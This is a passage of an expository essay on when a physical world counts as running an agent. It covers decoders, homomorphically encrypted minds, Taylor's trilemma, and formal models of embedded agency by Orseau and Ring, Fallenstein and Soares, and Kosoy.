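Researchers who study neural networks usually allow only linear decoders, partly because later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Rotating the space of its neurons' values revealed the expected algorithm, but sorting the neurons into groups did not. But allowing only linear decoders can miss real structure, because some small recurrent networks store sequences in a form that no linear map can read. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between missing such structure and accepting trivial matches the "non-linear representation dilemma", and see no principled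 way to trade a decoder's complexity against its accuracy. They found that language models needed less complex decoders for a perfect match as training progressed, which suggests that it is better to treat a decoder's complexity as a matter of degree than to set a cut-off.

Geiger and colleagues would leave the definition of implementation unrestricted and ask which implementations help to predict a system's behaviour on new inputs. This makes sense for explaining a network, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a world contains a mind, because the answer should not depend on what an outside observer finds useful to predict.

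### Running an agent under encryption

With encryption, a decoder can need little computation and still be hard to find. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a machine compute on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without its operator being able to read either. Buterin's *Introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* gives the example of a company that filters someone's emails for spam without being able to read them. Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation. For two bits x and y, xy is 1 only if both are 1, and x + y − 2xy is 1 only if exactly one is.

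A toy scheme from Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, shows how this works. It encrypts a bit x as

c = x + pq,

where the key p is a prime number and q is any non-zero whole number. Dividing c by p and keeping the remainder gives back x. Adding encrypted bits also adds the original bits, as long as their sum stays below p.

With the key 5, we can encrypt the two-bit agent's inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 as 36, 21, 35, 36. A world that starts at 0 and adds these numbers goes through the following totals:

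| World's total | Remainder after division by 5 | Agent's state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 36 | 1 | 01 |
| 57 | 2 | 10 |
| 92 | 2 | 10 |
| 128 | 3 | 11 |

The world does the adding here, and the decoder only decrypts. A longer run needs a larger key, and the decoder then takes the remainder modulo 4 as a last step.

This scheme is not secure, because anyone who has two encryptions of 0, such as 35 and 15, can find the key by computing their greatest common divisor. Secure schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each encrypted value. The errors grow as the machine computes. Craig Gentry's bootstrapping method periodically reduces them by running the decryption procedure under encryption.

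A 256-bit random seed can generate the whole key, so an encrypted agent needs a decoder only slightly longer than the one for an unencrypted copy. The decoder is also fast, because its work depends on the size of the agent's state and not on how much the agent computed to reach it. A limit on the decoder's work per step can therefore admit an encrypted chess program that does a lot of computation before each move. A constant-depth limit would exclude the program, because decryption in the usual schemes requires adding up many numbers. Excluding it seems wrong if the world is doing all the agent's computation.

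### Decoders that exist but are hard to find

A decoder without the key can try the 2^256 possible seeds (about 10^77) in turn until the decrypted states obey the agent's rule. In the toy example, key 11 gives the remainders 0, 3, 2, 4, 7, which stand for the states 00, 11, 10, 00, 11. The agent cannot go from 00 to 11 in one step, so this key is wrong. The search program is short, but it would never finish in practice. It still gets about the same score as the fast decoder under Levin's sum, because the key adds 256 bits to the fast decoder's length, while the search adds 256 to the logarithm of the search program's running time.

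A decoder that needs little computation can therefore exist even if nobody can feasibly find it. Similarly, an efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist and yet be intractable to find, a point Aaronson added to the 2011 essay and credited to the mathematician Gil Kalai.

The trace test D(r[a]) = τ requires only that a permitted decoder exist. If someone also had to be able to find it, the result would depend on who was looking. The person who made the key would have the decoder at once, but if they lost the key, the world would no longer count as running the agent, although none of its steps had changed. Existence is therefore the better criterion for a fact about the world. Under this criterion, though, a computation that looks like noise might run an agent, and no feasible inspection could rule this out.

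The key may also be in the run itself. If someone in the world generated it, the decoder can read it from that earlier moment, even if they later destroyed it, and needs only the key's address, which may be shorter than the key. If the encrypted state arose by chance and no key ever existed, the decoder has to contain one. The extra 256 bits make little difference to a cut-off on length, but a rule that weights matches by 2^−(ℓ(D) + ℓ(a)) would give the agent 2^−256 times the weight of an unencrypted copy. It is hard to believe that encryption makes a mind so much less real, or that it matters so much whether someone once wrote down the key.

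### Taylor's trilemma

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, argued in October 2025 that encrypted minds create a problem for physicalism. Taylor assumed that a program on a digital computer can be conscious, and that some form of homomorphic encryption resists every attack the physical universe could carry out in polynomial time. A company might then employ simulated brains and encrypt them while they work, hoping to get the results without anyone experiencing the work. If the key is at hand, the encryption is only another layer of software, and Taylor doubted that such a layer could remove the experience. The original thought experiment was Aaronson's.

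Moving the key a centimetre away should not affect the simulated mind, and neither should repeating the move until the key is a light year away. Destroying the key there should not affect the mind either, because the event would be too distant to influence it. A conscious mind could therefore exist under encryption with no key anywhere. It would know what it was experiencing, but even someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe could not work out that experience in polynomial time.

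Taylor saw three possible conclusions. The first is that mind exceeds reality, meaning that even complete knowledge of reality would not efficiently determine what the mind experiences. The second is that reality has more computing power than physics, much as someone in our universe could break codes used by creatures inside a simulated Game of Life. The third is that reality contains information missing from physics, perhaps about high-level patterns. Taylor found the first the least intuitive and noted that either of the others would make strict physicalism false.

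Several readers saw nothing wrong with a mind whose contents are hard to compute. One compared such a mind to a rainbow, whose appearance to an observer depends entirely on physics but may be very hard to reconstruct from the positions of particles. Taylor answered that rainbows are not obviously hard in this sense, since nothing about them resembles a cryptographic problem, and that any appearance this hard to compute raises the same question. This answer relies on the intuition that some process produces our experiences, so a difficult computation must take place somewhere.

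Finding an encrypted agent's key is the hard computation, but the agent does not need anyone to find it. Taylor's argument shows at most that no single efficient rule identifies the minds in every possible physical state. Each encrypted mind could still have its own efficient decoder with the key built in. The trace test needs only a decoder for the world in question, so an encrypted agent can pass it without our having to accept any of Taylor's three conclusions. Someone who wants one law that connects all physical states to minds still faces the trilemma, unless they accept that the law may be very hard to apply.

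In another reply, a commenter proposed looking at the mind from inside the encryption. Many encryption schemes have a public key that lets anyone encrypt data but not decrypt it. An observer could use this key to encrypt a copy of themselves and let the copy examine the hidden mind. The copy would learn what the mind was thinking but could not tell anyone outside. Taylor replied that such an observer no longer works only at the level of basic physics. The commenter later doubted that a public key would always be available.

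One reader worried that if minds can be encrypted, every string of bits encodes every mind under some key. This is true if the key may be as long as the message. A one-time pad combines an n-bit message with a random n-bit key, and for any two n-bit strings, some key turns one into the other. But if the key has only 256 bits, the counting bound makes a chance match with a long, complex trace very unlikely.

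### One run, two computations

Taylor did not know whether anyone could deliberately encrypt two minds at once. In Wegloop and Vach's scheme it is easy. The totals 0, 36, 57, 92 and 128 also have meaningful remainders after division by 7:

| World's total | State with key 5 | State with key 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 36 | 01 | 01 |
| 57 | 10 | 01 |
| 92 | 10 | 01 |
| 128 | 11 | 10 |

With the key 7, the encrypted inputs 36, 21, 35, 36 stand for 1, 0, 0, 1, and the totals give the agent's correct trace for those inputs, so the same series of additions matches two different executions of the agent. Wegloop and Vach prove that for any two different prime keys and any two messages of equal length, some list of numbers decrypts to one message under the first key and to the other under the second. They also put nine encrypted bits through a small circuit of logic gates. The output, −1,223,600,000,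 decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5, the correct results for the two messages.

They use this to argue that no computer can simulate consciousness. Suppose a program P behaves exactly like a certain person, and that identical behaviour guarantees indistinguishable experiences. Take two video inputs to P, one of someone asking the person's name and one of a cat playing with yarn. Under different keys, the same encrypted input can stand for either video. If we encrypt the first video, run P under encryption and decrypt the result with the first key, the whole procedure behaves like the person hearing the question. If we use the second video and its key, the procedure behaves like the person watching the cat. But the encrypted computation is the same in both cases. If the experience depends only on that computation, it would have to be the same in both cases too, yet the two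 experiences are clearly different.

Wegloop and Vach also consider whether the experience depends on how the input came about. They reply that a random number generator could produce the same encrypted input, and that it would then be unclear which history produces the right experience.

The contradiction disappears if the encrypted computation produces two experiences. There is good reason to think it contains two executions, because remainders after division by 5 and by 7 vary independently, so one number can carry a separate value for each key. When the world adds two such numbers, it updates both values. Combining the messages saves no space, since the encrypted data need at least two bits for every pair of original bits. The process resembles a computer that runs two copies of one program on different inputs and stores their data together.

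Wegloop and Vach consider this answer but think it implies that minds are almost everywhere. They argue that if a computation produces every experience one can interpret it as simulating, then a box of shaking sand produces a vast number of experiences. In their calculation, an observer chooses n binary facts about the sand that initially match a program's input, then waits for the same facts to match its output. If there are 2n facts to choose from and n is large, some choice will probably succeed almost immediately.

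The calculation gives the observer too much freedom. Specifying which 1,000 of the 2,000 facts to use takes up to 1,994 bits, not counting their order, while the output they have to match contains only 1,000 bits. A limit on the length of the decoder and address therefore excludes the sand. The same limit allows the two encrypted executions if they are long enough, because each needs only a short key that works at every step. The sand also matches only the input and output, whereas the encrypted world goes through all the steps in between.

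### The lattice results of November 2026

Most homomorphic encryption relies on *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations with small random errors. LWE is closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE add algebraic structure that makes encryption faster but might also help an attacker. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of these structured problems. The attack appeared in one of four papers whose results, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), came from unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude models.

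The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the degree, which measures the size of each structured component, and the number of components is fixed. If we take the exponent to be exactly log₂ n and ignore other factors, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 increases the time from 2^100 to 2^121, while an attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048. The ignored factors are enormous, and the group estimated that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the current US standards for structured lattices.

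Those standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these are much smaller than the attack requires. Homomorphic schemes often use degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands, so the attack's slow growth matters more for them, and the group's estimates do not cover them. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin thinks the attack affects the assumptions behind the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS. GSW, a much slower scheme based on plain LWE, is unaffected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also took Anthropic's other findings as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure against quantum computers.

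Taylor's assumption survives because it requires only one homomorphic scheme that resists polynomial-time attacks, and schemes based on plain LWE remain candidates. Unlimited computation with these schemes usually requires the further assumption that it is safe to publish the key encrypted under itself. Even for the structured problems, n^(log n) eventually grows faster than any polynomial, as does the running time of the separate non-quantum attacks that the group mentions, which is slightly less than exponential.

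If someone found a fast attack on all these schemes, outsiders could recover the keys and find the decoders. The worlds would still run the same encrypted agents, but Taylor's argument would need a different kind of encryption. There are few alternatives. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Scheme Could Protect Sensitive Data During Cloud Computation* describes an MIT scheme that avoids the standard tools, but it allows only a limited number of operations on encrypted data, too few to keep an agent running indefinitely.

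## Models in which the world itself computes the agent, from 2012

The tests so far look for an agent in a finished run. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) instead describes a model in which someone writes an agent's starting program into a world, and the world does all the computing from then on. The model specifies the agent's first bits and their location, so nobody has to search for the agent at the start.

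Orseau and Ring wanted a definition of intelligence for agents that are part of their environment, and they built on two earlier definitions. Shane Legg's measure scores a program by the rewards it would collect in every computable environment, with more weight for simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest score, even though it would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality* takes computing time into account. The program runs on a fixed machine and has a set time, for example 0.01 seconds, to choose each action. If it has no answer by then, the machine takes a default action. Under both definitions the program runs outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can damage it or switch it off.

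### The world rewrites the agent

In the first stage, *space embedding*, the agent's code and memory move into the world. At step t, the agent's current program πₜ writes a candidate c for its own successor. The world then produces the actual successor, πₜ₊₁. It may adopt the candidate unchanged, alter a few bits or erase everything. The value of the agent's situation is

V(h, πₜ) = Σ πₜ(c) · ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, πₜ, c) · [γₜ u(h′) + V(h′)],

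where the sum runs over all candidates and all successors. Here h is the history before step t, and h′ is the same history extended by πₜ, c and πₜ₊₁. The factor πₜ(c) is the probability that the program writes c, and ρ gives the probability that the world then produces πₜ₊₁. The utility function u rates the history from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t.

This equation needs no separate actions or observations, because the world writes camera images into the agent's memory and reads movements from it. The agent can also predict changes to itself, such as engineers giving it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. But no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in every world, even in the long run. The world can read the agent's code, so for every program, some world always gives that program a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1.

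At this stage a machine outside the world still runs πₜ. The machine has unlimited computing power and returns its results instantly, so the agent's thinking takes no time in the world.

### The world runs the agent

The second stage, *space-time embedding*, removes the outside machine. Its only contribution to the equation is the factor πₜ(c). Orseau and Ring replace this with ρ′(c | h, πₜ), the probability that the world itself produces c when it processes the bits of πₜ. Both factors now describe the same world, so they combine into one:

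ρ′(c | h, πₜ) · ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, πₜ, c) = ρ″(c, πₜ₊₁ | h, πₜ).

Since the world produces both the candidate and the successor, there is no longer any reason to keep them apart. If we treat the pair as a single new state, call the combined probability ρ again and renumber the steps, we get the final equation,

V(past) = Σ ρ(πₜ | past) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum runs over all possible πₜ.

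| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π₁ | The agent's starting program |
| πₜ | The state of the agent's part of the world at step t |
| past | The sequence of states from π₁ to πₜ₋₁ |
| ρ | The law of the world, or the designer's beliefs about it, as a probability for each next state |
| u | A rating from 0 to 1 for the sequence so far |
| γₜ | The weight of step t; all the weights add up to 1 |
| V | The expected sum of weighted ratings from step t onward |

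The probability of πₜ depends on the whole past because πₜ may cover only a small part of the world, and earlier states can contain information about the rest.

The best agent is the starting program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁). Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long, because it has to be ready from the start for every world that ρ allows. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to π₁, so the agent may grow beyond it at the next step. The model needs no time limit, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets.

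### A tape and a heart

Orseau and Ring offer two ways to picture this. One is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which contains the agent. The machine uses this tape as ordinary working memory, with no special interface for the agent, and its heads need not move in step. More agents require more tapes.

The other is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The starting program fills a square of cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. Some pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 afterwards. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting program has to avoid them.

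Suppose the first 100 steps each have a weight of 0.01 and later steps have none. Program A does nothing to protect its heart, which lasts indefinitely in a quiet world but only until step 10 in a world with gliders. Program B builds a shield that stops gliders but wears out, so its heart lasts until step 80 in either world. V(π₁) adds up the utility from step 2 onward:

| | Quiet world | World with gliders | Value if gliders have a 50% chance | Value if gliders have a 10% chance |
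|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Program B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neither program has to represent the utility function or the fact that it is being evaluated, because a designer outside the world computes the values and picks the best program. Orseau and Ring think this also avoids the puzzles of self-reference that arise when an agent works out the consequences of its own calculations. The best program deals with such puzzles to whatever extent helps it in its world.

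### The window on the agent

In the trace test D(r[a]) = τ, this model fixes the address a at the first step and uses the simplest possible decoder D, which copies the bits unchanged. But it has no independent trace τ to compare them with. Whatever πₜ contains counts as the next state in the sequence, so a match would establish nothing.

Suppose π₁ is a square of 10 by 10 cells that contains the two-bit agent's state and a circuit for adding inputs. In one world the circuit works, and two of the cells go through the states 00, 01, 10, 10 and 11. In another, a glider wrecks the circuit before the first addition, and the square contains only debris from then on. Both worlds produce a valid sequence π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. The utility function may rate the sequences differently, but the model does not imply that the second world stopped running the agent.

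Orseau and Ring recognised that the notation could mislead, because once the agent and the world interact, the boundary between them may blur or disappear. πₜ is then only a window on the part of the world that the utility function rates. The agent may also drift out of its original cells. If everything in the 10-by-10 square moved sideways at a glider's horizontal speed of one cell every four ticks, it would all have left the square after 40 ticks, and a fixed window would show whatever had replaced it.

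The window can instead cover the whole world from the second step on, while π₁ stays within its l bits. The window then includes the agent wherever it is, but the utility function u must include a way to locate it. If u rates the survival of a heart, it needs a rule for recognising the heart anywhere in the grid, which amounts to putting a decoder and an address inside u. This brings back the problem of spurious matches. A particular pattern of 3 by 3 cells occurs by chance about once in every 512 places, so a random grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells contains about 2,000 copies of it. A larger heart makes chance matches rarer, but a world could still destroy the rest of the agent and preserve the heart.

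The model can therefore do without a decoder only because it leaves open whether a later state still belongs to the agent. Orseau and Ring list this among the questions their framework raises. They ask whether the agent's identity lies in its starting program, its utility function or its weights, where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what it means for the agent to live or die. They also ask, without trying to answer, which worlds most probably produced a given set of bits that implements an intelligent agent, a question that makes no sense if agents exist from the first step.

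### Supplying ρ in advance

Soares objected that the designer has to provide ρ, which already contains the designer's beliefs about the world. The equation therefore explains little about how an agent inside a world should form such beliefs. For example, program B above is better than program A if gliders have a 50% chance, and A is better if they have a 10% chance, but the equation doesn't help in choosing between these figures. Orseau and Ring conceded that they had very little insight into ρ.

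They had suggested using a version of the universal prior, biased by what we know about our world. This answers part of the objection, since the designer would not need to know the true world program. But a world program generates a run, while ρ requires probabilities for the states of a window. Each program in the mixture would therefore need a rule for identifying which part of its run is the window. Soares's question about which machines embed a given algorithm would then arise again for every hypothesis.

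Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, asked what happens when the agent, rather than an outside designer, uses Orseau and Ring's framework to choose its next program. AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility, but an agent in this framework has to treat them as part of the world and check that they will behave well. The advantage is that the agent can consider radical changes, such as spreading itself over many computers with no single successor, in the same way as it considers leaving its code alone.

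The check is difficult, however. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that departs from a safe default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To approve a successor that works the same way, it has to trust the successor's proofs. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove that a statement is true if the theory proves it, unless the theory can already prove the statement. An agent that had this trust in its own theory could prove that every action was at least as good as the default.

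They give an informal version in which an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument that it will still get pressed. So it waits, and every later version does the same. Using a slightly weaker theory for each successor avoids the paradox but allows only a fixed number of rewrites. A better solution, an infinite series of theories in which each trusts the next, works only for certain kinds of statements. Selecting programs from outside therefore avoids self-reference only as long as the programs do not select their own successors.

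Fallenstein and Soares also bring back a boundary for the agent, which makes an observation and then takes an action. They assign some probability to this boundary breaking down at the next step, and represent everything that might follow by one expected utility. This is a reasonable simplification for studying proofs, but it doesn't describe what the agent becomes after that.

### An agent made of chosen cells

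Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, draw the agent's boundary explicitly, as do Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents predict their own actions. The three models mark the agent in different ways, and none could find it in an arbitrary run:

| Model | What marks the agent | Can the world rewrite the agent? | Why it cannot recognise an unmarked agent |
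|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Ring | Its starting bits | Yes | Any later contents of the window are acceptable |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Fixed sets of cells | Yes, but the damage counts as input | Every finite patch of cells has a suitable boundary |
| Meulemans and colleagues | The labels "action" and "percept" in a history | The model leaves this out | A run has no such labels |

Lewandowski and colleagues start from the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that an agent should never stop learning because the world is too big for it to master. Researchers usually model this situation by limiting an agent's memory or computing power by hand. An agent inside a world is limited automatically, because it is smaller than the world that computes it.

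Lewandowski and colleagues consider worlds that can run any algorithm and apply the same local rule everywhere, as the Game of Life does. The agent consists of three finite sets of cells, for inputs, outputs and internal state. One agent step may take k ticks of the world. They prove that if the internal cells after k ticks depend only on their present contents and on the input cells, the agent is equivalent to one that receives observations from a partly hidden world and acts on it.

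In Life, a cell's next state depends on itself and its 8 neighbours, and its state two ticks later depends on itself and the 24 cells around it. Any finite patch has a boundary of this kind, so an empty patch can serve as the internal state of an "agent" just as well as one that contains a computer. The definition is useful for studying what any embedded agent can and cannot do, but it gives no reason to pick one patch over another.

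It also fits poorly with the way we describe computers. Suppose the two-bit agent and its adding circuit occupy a patch of 10 by 10 cells, and each addition takes 100 ticks. A disturbance can travel one cell per tick, so the boundary can include all 44,000 cells within 100 cells of the patch. A protective wall does not help, because the condition has to hold for every possible state of the world, including those in which something breaks through. The circuit therefore fails the condition when the input set contains only the cell that holds the next input bit. Expanding the input set to the whole boundary makes the circuit pass, but its program is then the physics of the patch, and addition modulo 4 describes only what happens when no disturbance interferes with the circuit.

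The set of cells chosen as the agent is fixed, so the model cannot represent an agent that moves or grows. If an agent travels across the grid, the model still treats the internal cells it left behind as the agent. Orseau and Ring's agent can at least grow beyond its original length.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure, *interactivity*, that might seem able to separate a mind from an empty patch. It is

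K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that outputs the future behaviour when given the past, and the world itself serves as the universal machine. The measure is low for an empty patch, whose behaviour is simple, and for random noise, whose past doesn't help to predict its future. But a patch that replays the same random 1,000-bit recording over and over scores about 1,000 for the next 1,000 bits, close to the maximum. Its future is complex, and its past contains an exact copy. High interactivity is therefore no guarantee that a patch learns, let alone that it runs a particular agent.

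Their experiments address a different question, about methods of continual learning. They trained neural networks to increase an approximation of interactivity based on prediction errors. There was no outside environment, so each network observed only its own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and more depth raised it considerably, while networks with a standard nonlinearity collapsed. Lewandowski and colleagues use Life only to show that suitable worlds exist and do not propose programming an agent in it.

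### Agents that predict their own actions

In the model of Meulemans and colleagues, each universe assigns probabilities to histories of alternating actions and percepts. The agent is the part that gives the probability of the next action given the history, and the environment is the part that gives the probability of the next percept given the history and the action. Because these agents predict their own actions, they can learn about the world from what they do. Suppose an agent plays a game against a copy of itself and gives equal weight to a universe in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. When it considers cooperating, the probability it assigns to the copy cooperating rises from 50% to 100%.

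To put the two-bit agent into this form, we can treat its states as actions and its inputs as percepts:

00, 1, 01, 1, 10, 0, 10, 1, 11.

One program might produce the actions by keeping a running total, while another might recount all the inputs at every step. Both give every history the same probability, so they describe the same universe. The prior weight of a universe is a sum over all the machines that generate it, and this sum does not show what happens inside each machine. To apply the model to a grid world, someone would first have to specify which cells at which ticks are the actions and which are the percepts, which requires an address and a decoder. Even then, they could not use the model to distinguish the adding circuit from Chalmers's notebook.

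Meulemans and colleagues offer one formal notion of embedding. They take an environment with places for several agents and fill some with fixed policies, which leaves an environment for the remaining agents. The places are again given as part of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues also leave out the possibility that the world modifies an agent's policy, which was central to Orseau and Ring's first stage.

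*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) shows how a similar agent can deal with part of that problem. In one example, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them, and it always plans to behave properly. Wyeth's agent chooses only its current action and predicts later ones from experience, so it can learn that entering these rooms leads to bad behaviour. However, it may not trust itself to carry out a plan. It may refuse to jump into the water to reach another island, even if it could easily swim there, because it is not certain that it will swim once it is in.

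Wyeth also found that predicting actions and percepts together, rather than separately, makes less difference than one might expect. With a reflective oracle, a joint predictor gives every history the same probability, up to a constant factor, as separate predictors for the agent and the environment. An agent that starts with separate models can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and one that starts with a joint model can learn that it is not. This suggests that the joint model adds little information about where in the world the agent is.

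Wyeth notes that any agent inside a computationally bounded universe must be bounded too, so a theory of unbounded embedded agents may describe agents that cannot exist. The ideal agents of Meulemans and colleagues are incomputable, like Solomonoff's predictor, so they cannot occur exactly in the run of any world program, even if someone has labelled all the actions and percepts in advance.

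## Tests that replace the trace with behaviour or dependence, 2014 to 2021

Orseau and Ring wrote the agent's first bits into the world by hand. From 2014, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy tried to use only a description of the hardware the agent is supposed to run on. Kosoy proposed three measures of how intelligent a piece of code is, each correcting the one before. None of them requires searching for an execution trace. They led towards the idea that a world runs a program if the state of the world depends on the program's output. Infra-Bayesian physicalism turned this idea into a definition in 2021.

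### Worlds that begin by obeying the hardware

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* starts with an "innate model", N, of the machine that will run the agent. For example, N might describe a Turing machine with some sensor registers. The machine has to follow its rules, but the registers can change in any way, because N leaves the rest of the world open. A hypothesis H is a program that computes a history of the world in N's terms, and its weight is

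2^−L(H) × (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)).

Here L(H) is the length of H in bits, t(H) is how long the history stays compatible with N, and t is a constant expressing how long the designer expects N to hold. The first factor comes from the universal prior, and the second favours worlds in which the hardware works for a long time. To rate a piece of code, one supposes that the machine contains it at time 0 and computes the expected utility over all the weighted histories.

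Suppose t is 100 ticks. The second factor is about 0.01 for a hypothesis that violates N after 1 tick, 0.63 for one that lasts 100 ticks, and almost 1 for one that lasts 1,000 ticks. A hypothesis that fails after 1 tick must therefore be almost 7 bits shorter than one that lasts 1,000 ticks to get the same weight.

One commenter doubted that this penalty was large enough. The history 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on has a very short program, and if its first number agrees with N, it could outweigh every hypothesis that contains a working machine. Kosoy answered that a sufficiently large t suppresses such hypotheses. It does so relative to worlds where the hardware never fails. But for any t, lasting a million ticks instead of one increases the weight by at most a factor of a million, or 20 bits, and describing a world with a working machine could easily take more than 20 extra bits.

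The same commenter asked how a quantum hypothesis could count as compatible with a classical N, since it describes the world in completely different terms. Kosoy answered that H has to include the translation. A good hypothesis would combine quantum mechanics with a theory of how classical histories arise from it, so L(H) covers the translation as well as the world.

Kosoy soon gave up this measure, mainly because a single early violation of N makes it useless. Suppose the agent learns that its hardware broke N's rules at tick 3. Every hypothesis that fits this observation has the same t(H), so the second factor can't favour a world in which the hardware had one small flaw and then worked perfectly over one in which it has produced nonsense ever since. In Kosoy's example, N describes a human brain down to the level of quantum fields, and the agent discovers that it is a computer simulation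 detailed only down to molecules. N was almost right, yet the agent has lost its reason to trust its own mind and is no better off than a Boltzmann brain.

### An ideal run and a physical run

Kosoy's second measure keeps the hardware perfect by giving it a run of its own. The *ideal run*, X, always obeys N, so nothing in it can damage the machine. The *physical run*, Y, need not obey N or even contain the machine, but it is where utility counts. The score of a piece of code q is

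I(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ U(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q ] ] | N ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | A program that computes the ideal run X, drawn from the universal prior but restricted to runs that obey N |
| D | A program that computes the physical run Y, drawn from the universal prior without restriction |
| Q | A decoder that reads the agent's code from the ideal run |
| U | A utility from 0 to 1 for the physical run |
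| E_T, E_D | Averages over T and over D |
| E_L | An average over what is logically uncertain, given the assumption that the code is q |

The only link between the two runs is logical, in that assuming T's run contains the code q may change what one can prove about the utility of D's run. To estimate each binary digit of U, Kosoy imagined drawing proofs at random and comparing how often they prove under this assumption that the digit is 1 with how often they prove that it is 0.

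Suppose there are only two physical worlds. In the first, with weight 0.2, a factory loads a robot with code, and the utility is 1 if the code is q₁ and 0 if it is q₂. The second has weight 0.8, no robot, and a utility of 0.5. If the code in the ideal run and the code in the factory are provably the same, q₁ scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and q₂ scores 0.4. The world without a robot adds 0.4 to both scores, so we don't need to exclude it, or even decide whether it runs the agent. A flaw in the robot does not matter much either, as long as its behaviour still depends on the code.

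The logical link is the hard part. In Kosoy's account, T can serve as an approximate model of the process that builds imperfect copies of the agent in the physical world, but nobody has shown how strong such links are in a realistic case. When a reader asked for the calculation for something simple, such as a 32-bit adder or a thermostat, Kosoy replied that a literal calculation would be very complicated. The universal prior is uncomputable, and Kosoy was not sure that anyone had found the right definition of logical probability.

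### Gliders and transcoders

In the first measure, N also supplied the terms for defining utility. The second needs a utility for every possible physical run, including runs that look nothing like the agent's world. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life. One first fixes a way to read any run as the history of a grid of live and dead cells. Most of these histories break the rules of Life in many places, so one separates the cells that follow the rules from those that don't. The utility counts only gliders among the cells that follow the rules, and one specifies separately how to value the violations.

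*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* subtracts a penalty from the utility for each cell that violates the rules of Life. If the penalty is 0.1, a tick with 3 gliders and 5 violating cells contributes 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, before a discount for later ticks. The agent does not have to assume that its world follows the rules, though it will prefer worlds that do.

Kosoy argued that the result depends only weakly on how one reads the run. Suppose a world program D produces a history of Life in some other simple encoding. One can append a *transcoder*, a short program that converts this encoding into the chosen one, to get a new world program D′. If the transcoder has K bits, D′ has about 2^−K times the weight of D. Changing the encoding therefore changes the weight of any history by at most a constant factor, however long the history is. When asked about a game of Life on someone's own computer,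 Kosoy replied that the same argument applies. A short program can extract the cells from a description of our universe, so the universe with this program attached gets a significant weight.

The mathematical claim is correct, but the constant can be large. A transcoder of 30 bits gives a factor of about a billion. One commenter pointed out that this matters more for utilities than for predictions. A bad choice of universal machine makes Solomonoff's predictor commit a limited number of mistakes before the evidence corrects it, but no evidence can correct a utility function. The commenter also imagined an encoding that gives extra weight to histories in which the agent, after seeing certain data, is right to do something silly. Because the agent never knows its world completely, some such histories nearly always exist, and the encoding could lead it to take the silly action.

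Kosoy replied that the encoding must be reversible, so it cannot create or destroy information, and compared three examples. The first reads a 1 as a live cell, the second reads a 0 as a live cell, and the third sets each cell by combining all the bits up to that point. In all three, the agent's action has much the same effect on the number of gliders. Kosoy's reply did not solve the problem but likened it to a familiar one. Kosoy accepted that the encoding affects the weights, but only as strongly as the choice of universal machine does, since steering the agent takes a similarly complicated choice in either case.

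The transcoder argument is also too permissive as a test of what a world computes. Nothing limits how much the transcoder computes, so a short transcoder could do all the two-bit agent's adding for a world that only lists the inputs. The argument therefore shows that two encodings give comparable weights, but not that the world did the computing in both.

A related objection in the discussion of the same post was that the measure counts what a program outputs, but a program that outputs only a late part of a universe's history still has to compute everything before it. If those hidden computations also counted, the part that is output would have a much smaller share of the total. They don't count in Kosoy's framework, because utility depends on Y and not on how D computes it.

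### A reward for the right source code

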